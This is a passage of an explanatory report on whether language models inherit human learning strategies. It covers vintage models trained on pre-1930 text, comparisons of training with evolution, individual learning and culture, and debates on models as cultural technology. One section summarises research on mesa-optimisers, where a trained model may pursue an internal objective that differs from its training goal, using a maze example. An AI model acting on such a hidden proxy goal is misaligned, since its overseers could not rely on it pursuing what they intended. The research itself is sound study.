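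Later text also gets into the training data through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter that caught some of this text, but talkie can still give a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a vintage model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. A model could pick up a habit of checking answers the same way, so the base model is better for testing inheritance.

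Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to be stricter. They trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. To teach it to follow instructions, they used answers limited to words from a particular old passage and a short list of common function words. Claude wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote the rest.

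| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of training text | 1930 | 1913 |
| Weights | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Size of training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Score on easy school science questions | 55.8% | 43.3% |
| Recall of events before the cutoff | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Recall of events after the cutoff | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The science scores are for the base models, and the recall figures are for versions trained to follow instructions. An answer counted as recall only if it gave the right year and some correct information about the event. TypewriterLM recalled only 6 percent of the events from the period its training text was meant to cover, so that text may contain many more leaks than the low leakage rates suggest. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publication series that began before 1913. The library's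 catalogue had dated the later volumes by the year the series started.

Old-fashioned prose also affects test results. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the style of about 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. So a vintage model may fail to use a strategy only because the question is worded in modern prose.

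### Strategies that spread after the cutoff

With better vintage models, researchers could look for a learning strategy that was not yet widespread when the models' training text was written. Factorial experiments, which are planned to change several things together, are a good candidate. Scientists were changing one thing at a time long before 1913, but factorial experiments became common only after the statistician Ronald Fisher promoted them in the 1920s and 1930s.

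For the child with the ramps, a factorial experiment would mean testing steep and shallow slopes with both smooth and rough surfaces, which takes four runs. If d is how far the ball rolls,

effect of slope = (d(steep, smooth) + d(steep, rough)) / 2 − (d(shallow, smooth) + d(shallow, rough)) / 2

The same four runs also give the effect of the surface. If the two effects simply add up, changing one factor at a time would take six runs to base each average on as many measurements.

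Researchers could ask a 1913 model and a modern twin to plan such an experiment with as few runs as possible. If only the twin used a factorial design, but the 1913 model could still plan a simple controlled comparison, the strategy likely came from later text. If the 1913 model also came up with it, and no later text had leaked into its training data, modern models could also have reached it without inheriting it. A third version of the test would explain factorial design in the prompt, in period prose. If the 1913 model could then apply it to a new problem, it already had the ability to use the strategy and lacked only the idea.

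Today's vintage models are probably too weak for this, judging by their poor results on school science questions. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He asks whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This mainly tests discovery. Success would show that the model could learn something nobody had yet written down, which the second test of inheritance requires. If the model had trained only on the old text, its ways of reasoning would have to come from that text or from general abilities such as pattern-finding, but training on rewards as well could have produced some new ways of reasoning.

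Leaks would matter far more here than in a test of ordinary history. Several physics journals that published work on relativity began long before 1911, so the dating mistake that let in the Civil Rights Act could also let in the theory. A modern model used as a judge would have been trained on the answer and might reward steps towards it. Language is another obstacle, because talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he built on wrote in German.

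Even without these problems, a failure wouldn't show that the model had inherited nothing from physicists, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same literature and didn't find the theory either.

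## Which human layer does each stage of model training resemble?

People's ways of reasoning come from three layers of learning: genetic evolution, individual learning and culture. Researchers have compared pretraining with each of them, and which comparison we use affects what it would mean for a model to inherit a strategy. A model that checks its work is like an animal with a useful instinct if pretraining resembles evolution, but more like a student who picked up the habit from books if pretraining resembles individual learning.

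Much of this discussion starts from a distinction between two loops. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They described pretraining as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner one. A model's prediction depends on two things:

prediction = f(W, c)

Here W is the weights and c is the text in the prompt so far. The outer loop makes small changes to W after each batch of training text. The inner loop leaves W fixed, but c grows with every token, and the model's temporary internal state changes with it. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example, and 71.2 percent with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

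Brown and colleagues left open whether the inner loop learns new tasks or only recognises tasks from training. Later experiments, such as those with invented word endings, show that it can do more than recognise them.

The outer loop determines how the inner loop learns, but *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the two can differ in learning speed, update rule and the kinds of pattern they favour. GPT-3 needed a huge amount of text to learn English, but it could use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. There can also be a loop inside the inner loop. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that when one prompt contained several number-prediction tasks in a row, GPT-3 learned the last task better than the first. Its expectations had apparently adapted to the kind of task it was getting.

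Sources use the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the phases of training inner loops and developers' choices about how to train the outer loop. The terms indicate only that the outer process shapes the inner one.

### Learning without goals

Evolution is an outer loop that produced inner learners with their own goals. It selects for leaving descendants, yet some people choose not to have children. If in-context learning is also an inner loop, it might seem that a model capable of it must have its own goals too.

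*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training process is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. The trained model may or may not be one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer searched for a shape that would, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no searching itself.

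When training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call the model a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. A program that plans routes to red things would get just as much reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would head for the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues also illustrate the problem with evolution and human goals, but they warn that this analogy fails under close examination.

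A model can learn from new information in its context without comparing plans or aiming at an outcome. When the word "Zorbel" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies the word that followed it. A model that predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn can count the earlier draws and apply a formula.

A model that fits a line to pairs of numbers in its prompt is a harder case. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it possible that the layers of such models run a small version of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. Such a model would arguably meet the definition of an optimiser, but its objective would be to fit the numbers in that prompt, which is very different from wanting something to happen in the world.

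*From Frege to chatGPT* applies "mesa-optimization" to in-context learning in general, which is broader than the original definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so good performance on examples in a prompt doesn't show whether a model is one. A model that learns in context could still have goals, but researchers would need other evidence to show it.

### Pretraining as evolution

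Karpathy compares pretraining with evolution because both provide a starting point for later learning. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model knowledge and abilities before reinforcement learning begins. But he doesn't think the two processes work alike. He says pretraining produces ghosts rather than animals because it imitates what people have put on the internet.

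Patel objected that evolution has very little room to store knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Patel counted one byte per letter, which gives 3 gigabytes, but two bits per letter are enough, which gives about 0.75 gigabytes. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome with the neocortex, which has more than 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for every bit of genome. Byrnes concedes that counting connections is a poor measure of what a brain knows, but the genome is still far too small to specify most connections individually. By contrast, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly 200 times as much as the 0.75-gigabyte genome.

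Patel concluded that evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives models the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining also builds the circuits for in-context learning and problem-solving. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep these circuits, because models may rely on their knowledge too much.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect this conflict. A model that already understands a biology textbook gains little from learning how to learn from the textbook in its prompt. This problem didn't arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold a textbook, so people have to learn. Chan and colleagues' image experiments fit this argument, since models learned from context when memorising was difficult. The argument also implies that pretraining on random programs, which supplies no facts about the world, resembles evolution more closely than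 pretraining on text does.

Evolution and model training also divide their effort very differently. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that each brain learns for a lifetime, the population's genes change slightly, and learning starts again in new brains. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. During GPT-3's training, the inner loop, in which the model learns from its context, ran for at most 2,048 tokens before restarting. Prompts can now be far longer, but developers still put their effort into one large model rather than breeding millions of small ones.

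### Pretraining as a lifetime of learning

Pretraining changes a model's weights directly, much as experience changes the connections in a brain. Evolution can influence those connections only through genes. Byrnes therefore proposes another set of matches, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man as the example:

- The genome corresponds to the code that defines and trains the program.
- Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training.
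- The way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained program.

In this view, engineers take the place of evolution. Pope also thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is.

Learning strategies fit easily into this comparison. Byrnes mentions people who take a course on how to study and then learn other subjects better. The course affects how the brain learns next by adding to what it has learned, not by replacing its learning algorithm. A strategy that a model picks up from text could work the same way. Training would store it in the weights along with everything else, and it would affect how the model handles later problems.

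In this comparison, in-context learning also corresponds to working memory. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to something a person has in mind now. According to Patel's figures, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. When it processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure available space, not how much the model remembers, but they help explain why models answer questions about a chapter more accurately when the chapter is in the prompt.

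The biggest problem with this comparison is that people never stop learning. Byrnes imagines a learner who believes that higher prices reduce demand and then finds studies in which a minimum wage didn't increase unemployment. A person who reconciles the two ideas, whether in a lecture or at work, can build on the result for years. In a model such as GPT-3, the contradiction can change the weights during training, but afterward it can change only the model's temporary state. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

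Pretraining also uses far more language than a person does. A person may learn from about 100 million words, and 15 trillion tokens is enough for roughly 150,000 such people. A child gets many kinds of feedback, while pretraining provides only the error in predicting the next token. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a largely fixed part of the brain that sends training signals to the parts that learn. These signals are more varied and more specific to each species than the loss and reward functions used in AI.

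### Pretraining as taking in a culture

Learning within a lifetime may better describe how pretraining changes a model, but it leaves out where the material comes from. Unlike an animal that learns by itself from the world around it, a language model starts with what earlier people thought worth writing down.

Pope describes human culture in similar terms, as a source of better "training data" for each new generation. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. People pass some of it on, and even a small fraction can make a huge difference. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, then with 1.2 billion brain updates per generation,

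1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000

Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least one generation of natural selection, and nobody has measured what fraction of those updates survives into the next generation. The calculation shows how culture could be much faster than evolution, but the 100,000 figure is unreliable.

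In the interview with Karpathy, Patel used one of Pope's arguments to bring language models into this comparison. People had brains like ours tens of thousands of years before they had farming, and they needed much of that time to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge. Models get the results without that long buildup, because developers can train each new model on the same text as the last one, or on the last one's answers.

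Karpathy only half agreed, because he thought models had no culture of their own. People write books for one another, but no model was writing a book for other models to learn from. His claim was too strong even in 2025, since models such as Olmo-3-7B trained on worked solutions that other models had written. But people still chose which solutions to use and when to train on them.

Byrnes (2025) explains in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the comparison leaves out how people produce ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, which science and other kinds of cultural evolution require. When scientists find a mistake, they take it out of the next textbook, and the next generation learns from the improved version. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree. If a model noticed a mistake, the correction lasted only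 as long as the prompt, unless developers trained on it.

Pretraining on its own is therefore like a person taking in a culture, not like a whole culture. But a model has no teacher to interact with during pretraining. The child with the ramps could ask her teacher a question, and the teacher could see what she had misunderstood. People also choose whom to copy, and Fijians and Westerners do so by different rules. The training loss doesn't favor some sources over others, so a model gets as much credit for predicting a careless solution as for predicting a careful one. Developers make some of these choices for the model when they filter its training text.

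### The layers and stages compared

Mid-training resembles schooling because someone has selected the material, and reinforcement learning resembles trial and error. Karpathy suspects that people learn physical skills this way, but few intellectual ones.

| Process | What changes | What drives the change | How fast | How results are passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Genes in a population | Survival and reproduction | Over generations | DNA |
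| Individual learning | Connections in one brain | Rewards, pain, surprise and other signals | Seconds to years | Lost at death, unless other people learn them |
| Culture | Beliefs and practices in a population | What people choose to teach, copy and keep | Days to centuries | Speech, demonstration, writing and tools |
| Pretraining | Weights | Errors in predicting text, mostly by people | A small step per batch, over weeks or months | Exact copies of the weights |
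| Mid-training | Weights | Errors in predicting selected text, often by other models | Similar steps, on less text | Exact copies of the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Rewards for the model's own attempts | A small step per batch of attempts | Exact copies of the weights, or solutions used to train other models |
| In-context learning | Temporary internal state | The prompt, processed by fixed weights | Every token | Lost with the prompt, unless someone saves the text |

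No stage matches a human layer in every column. Pretraining looks most like individual learning when we compare what changes, and most like culture when we compare where the material comes from. It resembles evolution mainly in its role of preparing a model for the faster learning that follows.

What in-context learning resembles depends on what pretraining resembles. If pretraining is like evolution, in-context learning is like a lifetime of learning, as Patel described it. If pretraining is like a lifetime of learning, in-context learning is closer to keeping something in mind for an afternoon.

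Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, including whatever strategies training has stored in them, but a student has to rebuild a teacher's skill from what the teacher says and does. This difference, shown in the last column, remains whichever human layer a training stage is matched to.

### Many loops at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, describes a model and its training as a set of learning processes, ranked by how often each one updates. A component's frequency is the number of updates it makes per unit of time, where one unit is one training step on one piece of data. Searching for a single match for each stage assumes that a model has one loop per stage, which the paper rejects.

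The attention mechanism shows how a slow process can shape a fast one. In a simplified version called linear attention, the model keeps a temporary memory M, which starts at zero. Each token adds a value v to the memory, stored under a key k:

M_new = M_old + v kᵀ

When the model later looks something up with a query q, it gets each stored value back in proportion to how well its key matches the query:

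M q = Σ v (k · q)

Suppose the memory has stored "Quint" under a key for the preceding word, "Zorbel". If "Zorbel" appears again and the model uses it as a query, the query strongly matches that key, and the memory returns mostly "Quint". The model computes keys, values and queries by multiplying the token's representation by fixed weights (for example, k = W_k x). Pretraining sets these weights, so it determines how the memory stores and looks up the names that the prompt supplies.

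Behrouz and colleagues find another loop inside training itself. Many training methods use momentum, which means that each change to the weights also depends on earlier ones:

m_new = m_old + η ∇L(W)

W_new = W_old − m_new

Here ∇L(W) is the gradient of the loss, which measures how each weight affects the error, and η sets the step size. Because m is a memory of past gradients, Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a small learning process of its own. They also describe pretraining as a form of in-context learning in which the context is all the training data.

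After training, an ordinary transformer has only two speeds. Its attention mechanism responds to every token, and its weights don't change. Behrouz and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose rhythms range from less than one cycle a second to more than a hundred. Their system, Hope, has components that update at several speeds in between, and they report promising results on tasks such as learning new languages one after another. If developers adopt designs like this, it will become harder to distinguish training from use, and in-context learning from learning over a lifetime.

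*Nested Learning* is about networks and brains, not culture, but it gives a good reason to doubt that three human layers must line up with four stages of training. The number of learning loops in a model depends on how finely someone divides it. The paper may also count too much as a layer of learning. A memory of recent gradients helps training run smoothly, but it is hardly a layer in the sense that culture is, because it doesn't keep what works long enough for later learning to build on it.

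Behrouz and colleagues' list of ways knowledge can pass between levels is more useful here. A slow process can give a faster one its starting point, as genes do for a newborn's brain. One process can also produce the material that another learns from, as a teacher does by writing a textbook. In pretraining, the model learns from material that people produced, as a student does. Pretraining also gives the model a starting point for learning from a prompt, which is closer to what evolution did for people.

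## Are language models part of human culture or a new layer of learning?

Training a language model probably counts as a layer of learning in a loose sense, because it retains procedures that work and stores them in weights that shape how the model later learns from a prompt. Whether this layer is separate from culture is less clear. A school library also stores useful procedures and affects how children learn, but it belongs to the cultural layer because people wrote and chose the books, and the books have no effect until people read them.

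### Four conditions for a separate layer

No standard test separates one layer from another, so this report uses four conditions. A separate layer should have its own source of new practices (variation), its own way of determining which of them last (selection), its own store, and an influence on at least one other layer. The first three resemble variation, selection and transmission, the properties that *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses to describe how culture evolves.

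These conditions can't require complete independence, or culture would fail them. Culture depends on brains that genes built, and inherited tastes for sweet food and company affect what people copy. Culture is still separate from genetic evolution, because a better fishing knot can spread through a village in a week without anyone having more children. The equivalent for models would be a strategy that arises and spreads among them even though people would not have produced or kept it.

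The arithmetic of selection is the same in every layer. Suppose learners use one of two strategies, A and B, and copy each in proportion to how often it succeeds. If p is the share using A, and a and b are the two success rates, the share in the next round is

p_new = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If A succeeds 60 percent of the time and B 30 percent, A's share rises from 10 percent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent over four rounds. Boat builders follow this formula if they copy designs in proportion to each design's catch. So does a developer who has a model attempt problems, keeps the correct solutions and trains the next model to imitate them. But the builders choose for themselves and keep the results in their heads and boats, while the developer can have a program choose and keep the results in a model's weights. The four conditions are about differences like these.

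### Models as print, markets and card catalogues

The best-known view is that language models are part of culture in the same way that print is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place them in a long line of inventions that let people use what others have learned, including speech, pictures, writing, print, film and internet search. Developers could train large models only once the products of these earlier inventions were available in digital form.

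Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets and bureaucracies. A baker who sees the price of flour rise learns that flour is scarce without hearing about the drought that caused the shortage. The price is a lossy summary, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail and nobody can recover that detail from the price alone. A model similarly compresses an enormous body of writing into a form that people can question, shorten or rewrite. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

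People and other animals produce new ideas by acting on a changing world, revising their picture of it and setting themselves new goals. Cultural technologies then spread those ideas. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day produce ideas this way too, but they argue that large models are a different kind of system and that making them bigger won't turn them into agents.

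Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, defines "cultural technology" more exactly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). All technologies pass from person to person, but Shalizi reserves the term for those that change how people pass things on, such as writing and sound recording. Shalizi thinks that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

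Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored as habits, signs and chains of reasoning. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet can learn it. The control-of-variables strategy is intellect in the same sense, so this view is compatible with inherited learning strategies. If a model has absorbed the formulas for writing letters and scientific papers, it may well have absorbed the formulas for checking a sum. Users would then learn better by using a strategy stored in the model, much as they might by using a good handbook.

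Several versions of this view disagree about how much a model can add. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell says the version closest to Gopnik's treats culture mainly as useful knowledge of the world, which people gain by experimenting. A model has no such contact with the world, so it mostly transmits what people have learned. Leif Weatherby's structuralist version draws no sharp line between discovering and transmitting. If Weatherby is right, a model that recombines language is already producing culture, even without intending anything, and comparing it to a library understates what it does.

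In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a layer of learning doesn't have to contain agents. Genetic evolution, the oldest layer, has no goals. So even proof that models lack goals and beliefs would not settle whether their training forms a new layer.

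The view also fits some stages of training better than others. Shalizi describes a model as a device for reproducing the distribution of text in its training data, which is the aim of next-token training. Developers use reinforcement learning to move a model away from that distribution. Shalizi acknowledges this in a footnote and thinks the possibilities are huge. One example in the footnote is a hobbyist who makes pictures of a fantasy world with an image model and now trains it almost entirely on the output of its own earlier versions.

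### Libraries or librarians?

Language models constantly write new sentences, which a library can't do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, conclude that this difference isn't enough to refute the comparison between language models and libraries.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare blowing into a faulty photocopier, which makes a copy. The copy still refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. They call this derivative meaning. A program that copied single words at random from a pile of books would also produce words with derivative meaning, but it would form a sensible sentence only by accident. A better program might replace each name in a sentence with another name from the pile. It could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born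 in 1564", a false but meaningful sentence that nobody wrote. Its words and grammatical form would still come from people's writing.

They also offer a rough check for whether output inherits a feature, which is whether training on text with the feature reliably leads to output with it, and training on text without the feature leads to output without it. This is close to the first test of inheritance, dependence on human text. Wang and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a model's training data, which changed the word that set off careful reasoning. A strategy could be derivative just as a sentence can. A model that checks a sum nobody has done before may be applying a human procedure to new numbers, much as the name-swapping program puts a new name into an old sentence.

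Invented names are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose a model plans a garden for a user, names one of the paths "Fernway", and keeps using the name. The name can't get its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that path. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view can cover such cases only by becoming much more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind, including an intention to call the path "Fernway".

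Whether this counts as evidence for beliefs depends on interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald don't insist that the theory is true, but they argue that anyone who gives it some chance of being true should treat these cases as some evidence. Someone who thinks beliefs require consciousness or a body won't be persuaded.

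Librarians take part in culture, so even if models are librarians, that does not make them a new layer of learning. The argument better supports a second position, that models participate in human culture as well as storing it.

### Teapots and theorems

If language models only transmit existing knowledge, they should be good at familiar connections and bad at discovering new ones. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* describes the experiments, in which 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults answered questions about everyday objects.

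Children and adults first chose which objects went together, such as a compass and a ruler rather than a compass and a teapot. The children were right 88 percent of the time and the adults 84 percent. Then they had to solve problems without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is the most similar to a compass, but only the teapot has a circle to trace. The children chose a workable tool 85 percent of the time and the adults 95 percent.

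Five language models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4, got the same descriptions. They scored between 59 and 83 percent at matching objects and between 8 and 75 percent at choosing a workable tool. Guessing among the three objects would score 33 percent, so the model that scored 8 percent must have systematically chosen wrong answers, presumably the familiar ones. But the best model was only 10 points behind the children, a small gap to support a general claim about what models can't do.

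In a related experiment, children worked out how an unfamiliar machine operated by trying things on it. The researchers then described the children's experiments in words to several models, which struggled to draw the same conclusions. This bears more directly on learning strategies, because the models had trouble learning from evidence that was sufficient for a child. Yiu concluded that models can summarise conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a young human can, although the paper's full title more cautiously ends with "cannot (yet)".

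*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

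Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

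These proofs overturn the general conclusion about innovation, but they are compatible with the reasoning behind it. Farrell's reasoning is that models can't find out that they are wrong because they lack a direct link between contact with reality and what they learn. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can substitute for that link, without a body or a laboratory, because it rejects any faulty step. A model gets no comparable signal from reading about a teapot. On this reasoning, we would expect models to innovate first where they can easily and reliably find out that they have made a mistake. We can't tell from the 2023 results how well the models of late 2026 would handle an unfamiliar machine.

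A model can prove a new theorem without a new learning strategy, by using methods that mathematicians already teach, such as trying special cases and looking for counterexamples. The finished proof seldom shows which methods produced it. A model can also find a rare step by making many attempts with familiar methods. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People disagree about where the method came from. According to the article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

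The construction in the Unique Games proof is a better candidate for a new strategy. If mathematicians or models can use it on other problems, it will meet this report's definition of a learning strategy, as the shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits did on a much smaller scale. But it would still be a tool for one kind of mathematics. A new way of investigating as general as changing one thing at a time would be stronger evidence that models add to the stock of learning strategies as well as use it.

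### Machines that take part in culture

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines now affect variation, transmission and selection, the three processes by which culture evolves. An image generator adds variation when it combines an avocado with an armchair. A chatbot transmits culture when a student learns from it. A recommendation system selects when it determines which books or people a user comes across. People also select among machines, by choosing which model to use and by rating its answers.

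Their best evidence comes from Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was one it estimated a person would choose about one time in 10,000. A computer analysis of professional games found that human decisions had improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. AlphaGo's discovery entered human culture, and players both copied it and built on it, with moves that differed from both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's own.

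In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues sharply contrasted AlphaGo, which learned much of its game by playing against itself, with language models, which mainly learned to reproduce what people had written. They also expected the two approaches to merge. Developers have since trained language models with rewards on a large scale, so the contrast now applies more to base models than to the models people use.

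A model might also take part in culture by using language as a tool for its own thinking. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children acquire much of their thinking by learning to guide themselves with words they first heard from others. For example, a father helping with a jigsaw says, "Find the corners first." Later his daughter says it aloud to herself as she works, and eventually she only thinks it. Many learning strategies presumably pass from parent to child this way.

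*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes building artificial agents that develop in the same way. "Autotelic" means that the agents set their own goals. They would first learn from people's descriptions, advice and explanations, and then learn to produce such language themselves. An early system, IMAGINE, invented goals by recombining descriptions of earlier ones. For example, an agent of this kind that had heard "grasp the blue cup" and "move the green box" could set itself the goal of grasping the green box, even if it had never done so. Language gives the agent a source of variation because words are much easier to recombine than movements.

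A chain of thought looks rather like the stage at which the child talks to herself, since the model writes advice that it then uses. But the father chose his advice after watching his daughter struggle with that puzzle, and a model has no such teacher in pretraining. Reinforcement learning responds to the model's mistakes, but usually with a single number.

Colas and colleagues suggest that language models could also serve as a store of cultural knowledge that agents consult, test by experiment, correct and share. They warn that such a store can also hold a learner back. For example, astronomers' culture supported the idea that the sun goes round the earth, which delayed acceptance of a better one.

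Whether language models take part in culture depends partly on how we define it. Brinkmann and colleagues define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from other individuals. If a model counts as an individual, anything one model learns from another is culture, and no new layer is needed. This report defines the cultural layer as a process among people, which would exclude learning between models. But a definition shouldn't decide the matter. For models to form a separate layer, something about what lasts or spreads among them has to differ from what lasts or spreads in human culture.

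### The case for a new layer

The writer Susan Blackmore argued for something like a new layer of learning before large language models existed. The argument in *Temes* (Blackmore, 2010) starts from copying. Wherever copies vary and only some are copied again, new designs can accumulate. Genes were the first information to evolve this way. When our ancestors began to imitate one another, their habits, stories and skills became the second, which Blackmore calls memes, after Richard Dawkins. Digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select would be the third. Blackmore called its units "temes" and later changed the spelling in *Tremes*.

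It is difficult to show that machines do the selecting. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, a report of one of Blackmore's lectures, says that copying, variation and selection must all happen independently of people. It says this already happens, and gives the example of software that filters, varies and selects advertisements. But an advertisement usually survives because people click on it, so people still do much of the selecting. Blackmore had set a stricter standard in 2010, in reply to a reader who enjoyed following ideas around the internet. She said that the reader still wanted and chose the information, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems sought out information for their own purposes.

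Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, reject Blackmore's premise that cultural practices are replicators, because people seldom copy them exactly. But a layer of learning only needs to retain what works, so it doesn't require replicators.

Blackmore's argument is about digital information in general, and one based on how developers train language models can be stronger. The following version was written for this report and doesn't represent any particular author's view.

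One argument that language models are a new layer of learning concerns how they store strategies. A practice survives in human culture only if people can learn it. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that raw information is often too complex for people to take in and pass on, while a short rule may last. The control-of-variables strategy, for example, has spread partly because a ten-year-old can learn it in an afternoon. A model's weights can be copied exactly, so a strategy stored in them can last even if nobody could teach it, put it into words or notice it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defends the opposite view but accepts that some of a model's internal summaries may correspond to no human concept.

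The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what can happen when the filter is missing. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, it came as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, though a computer could check it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. The shorter version would take less than three days to read at the same pace.

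Selection during reinforcement learning also happens largely without people. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced millions of answers in training, far more than anyone could read, and a program rewarded the correct ones. People chose the problems but didn't decide which answers were correct. Similarly, dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, but breeding is still genetic evolution because the variation comes from mutation and recombination, and DNA stores the results. Developers could likewise steer a new layer of learning through their choice of rewards without making it part of culture.

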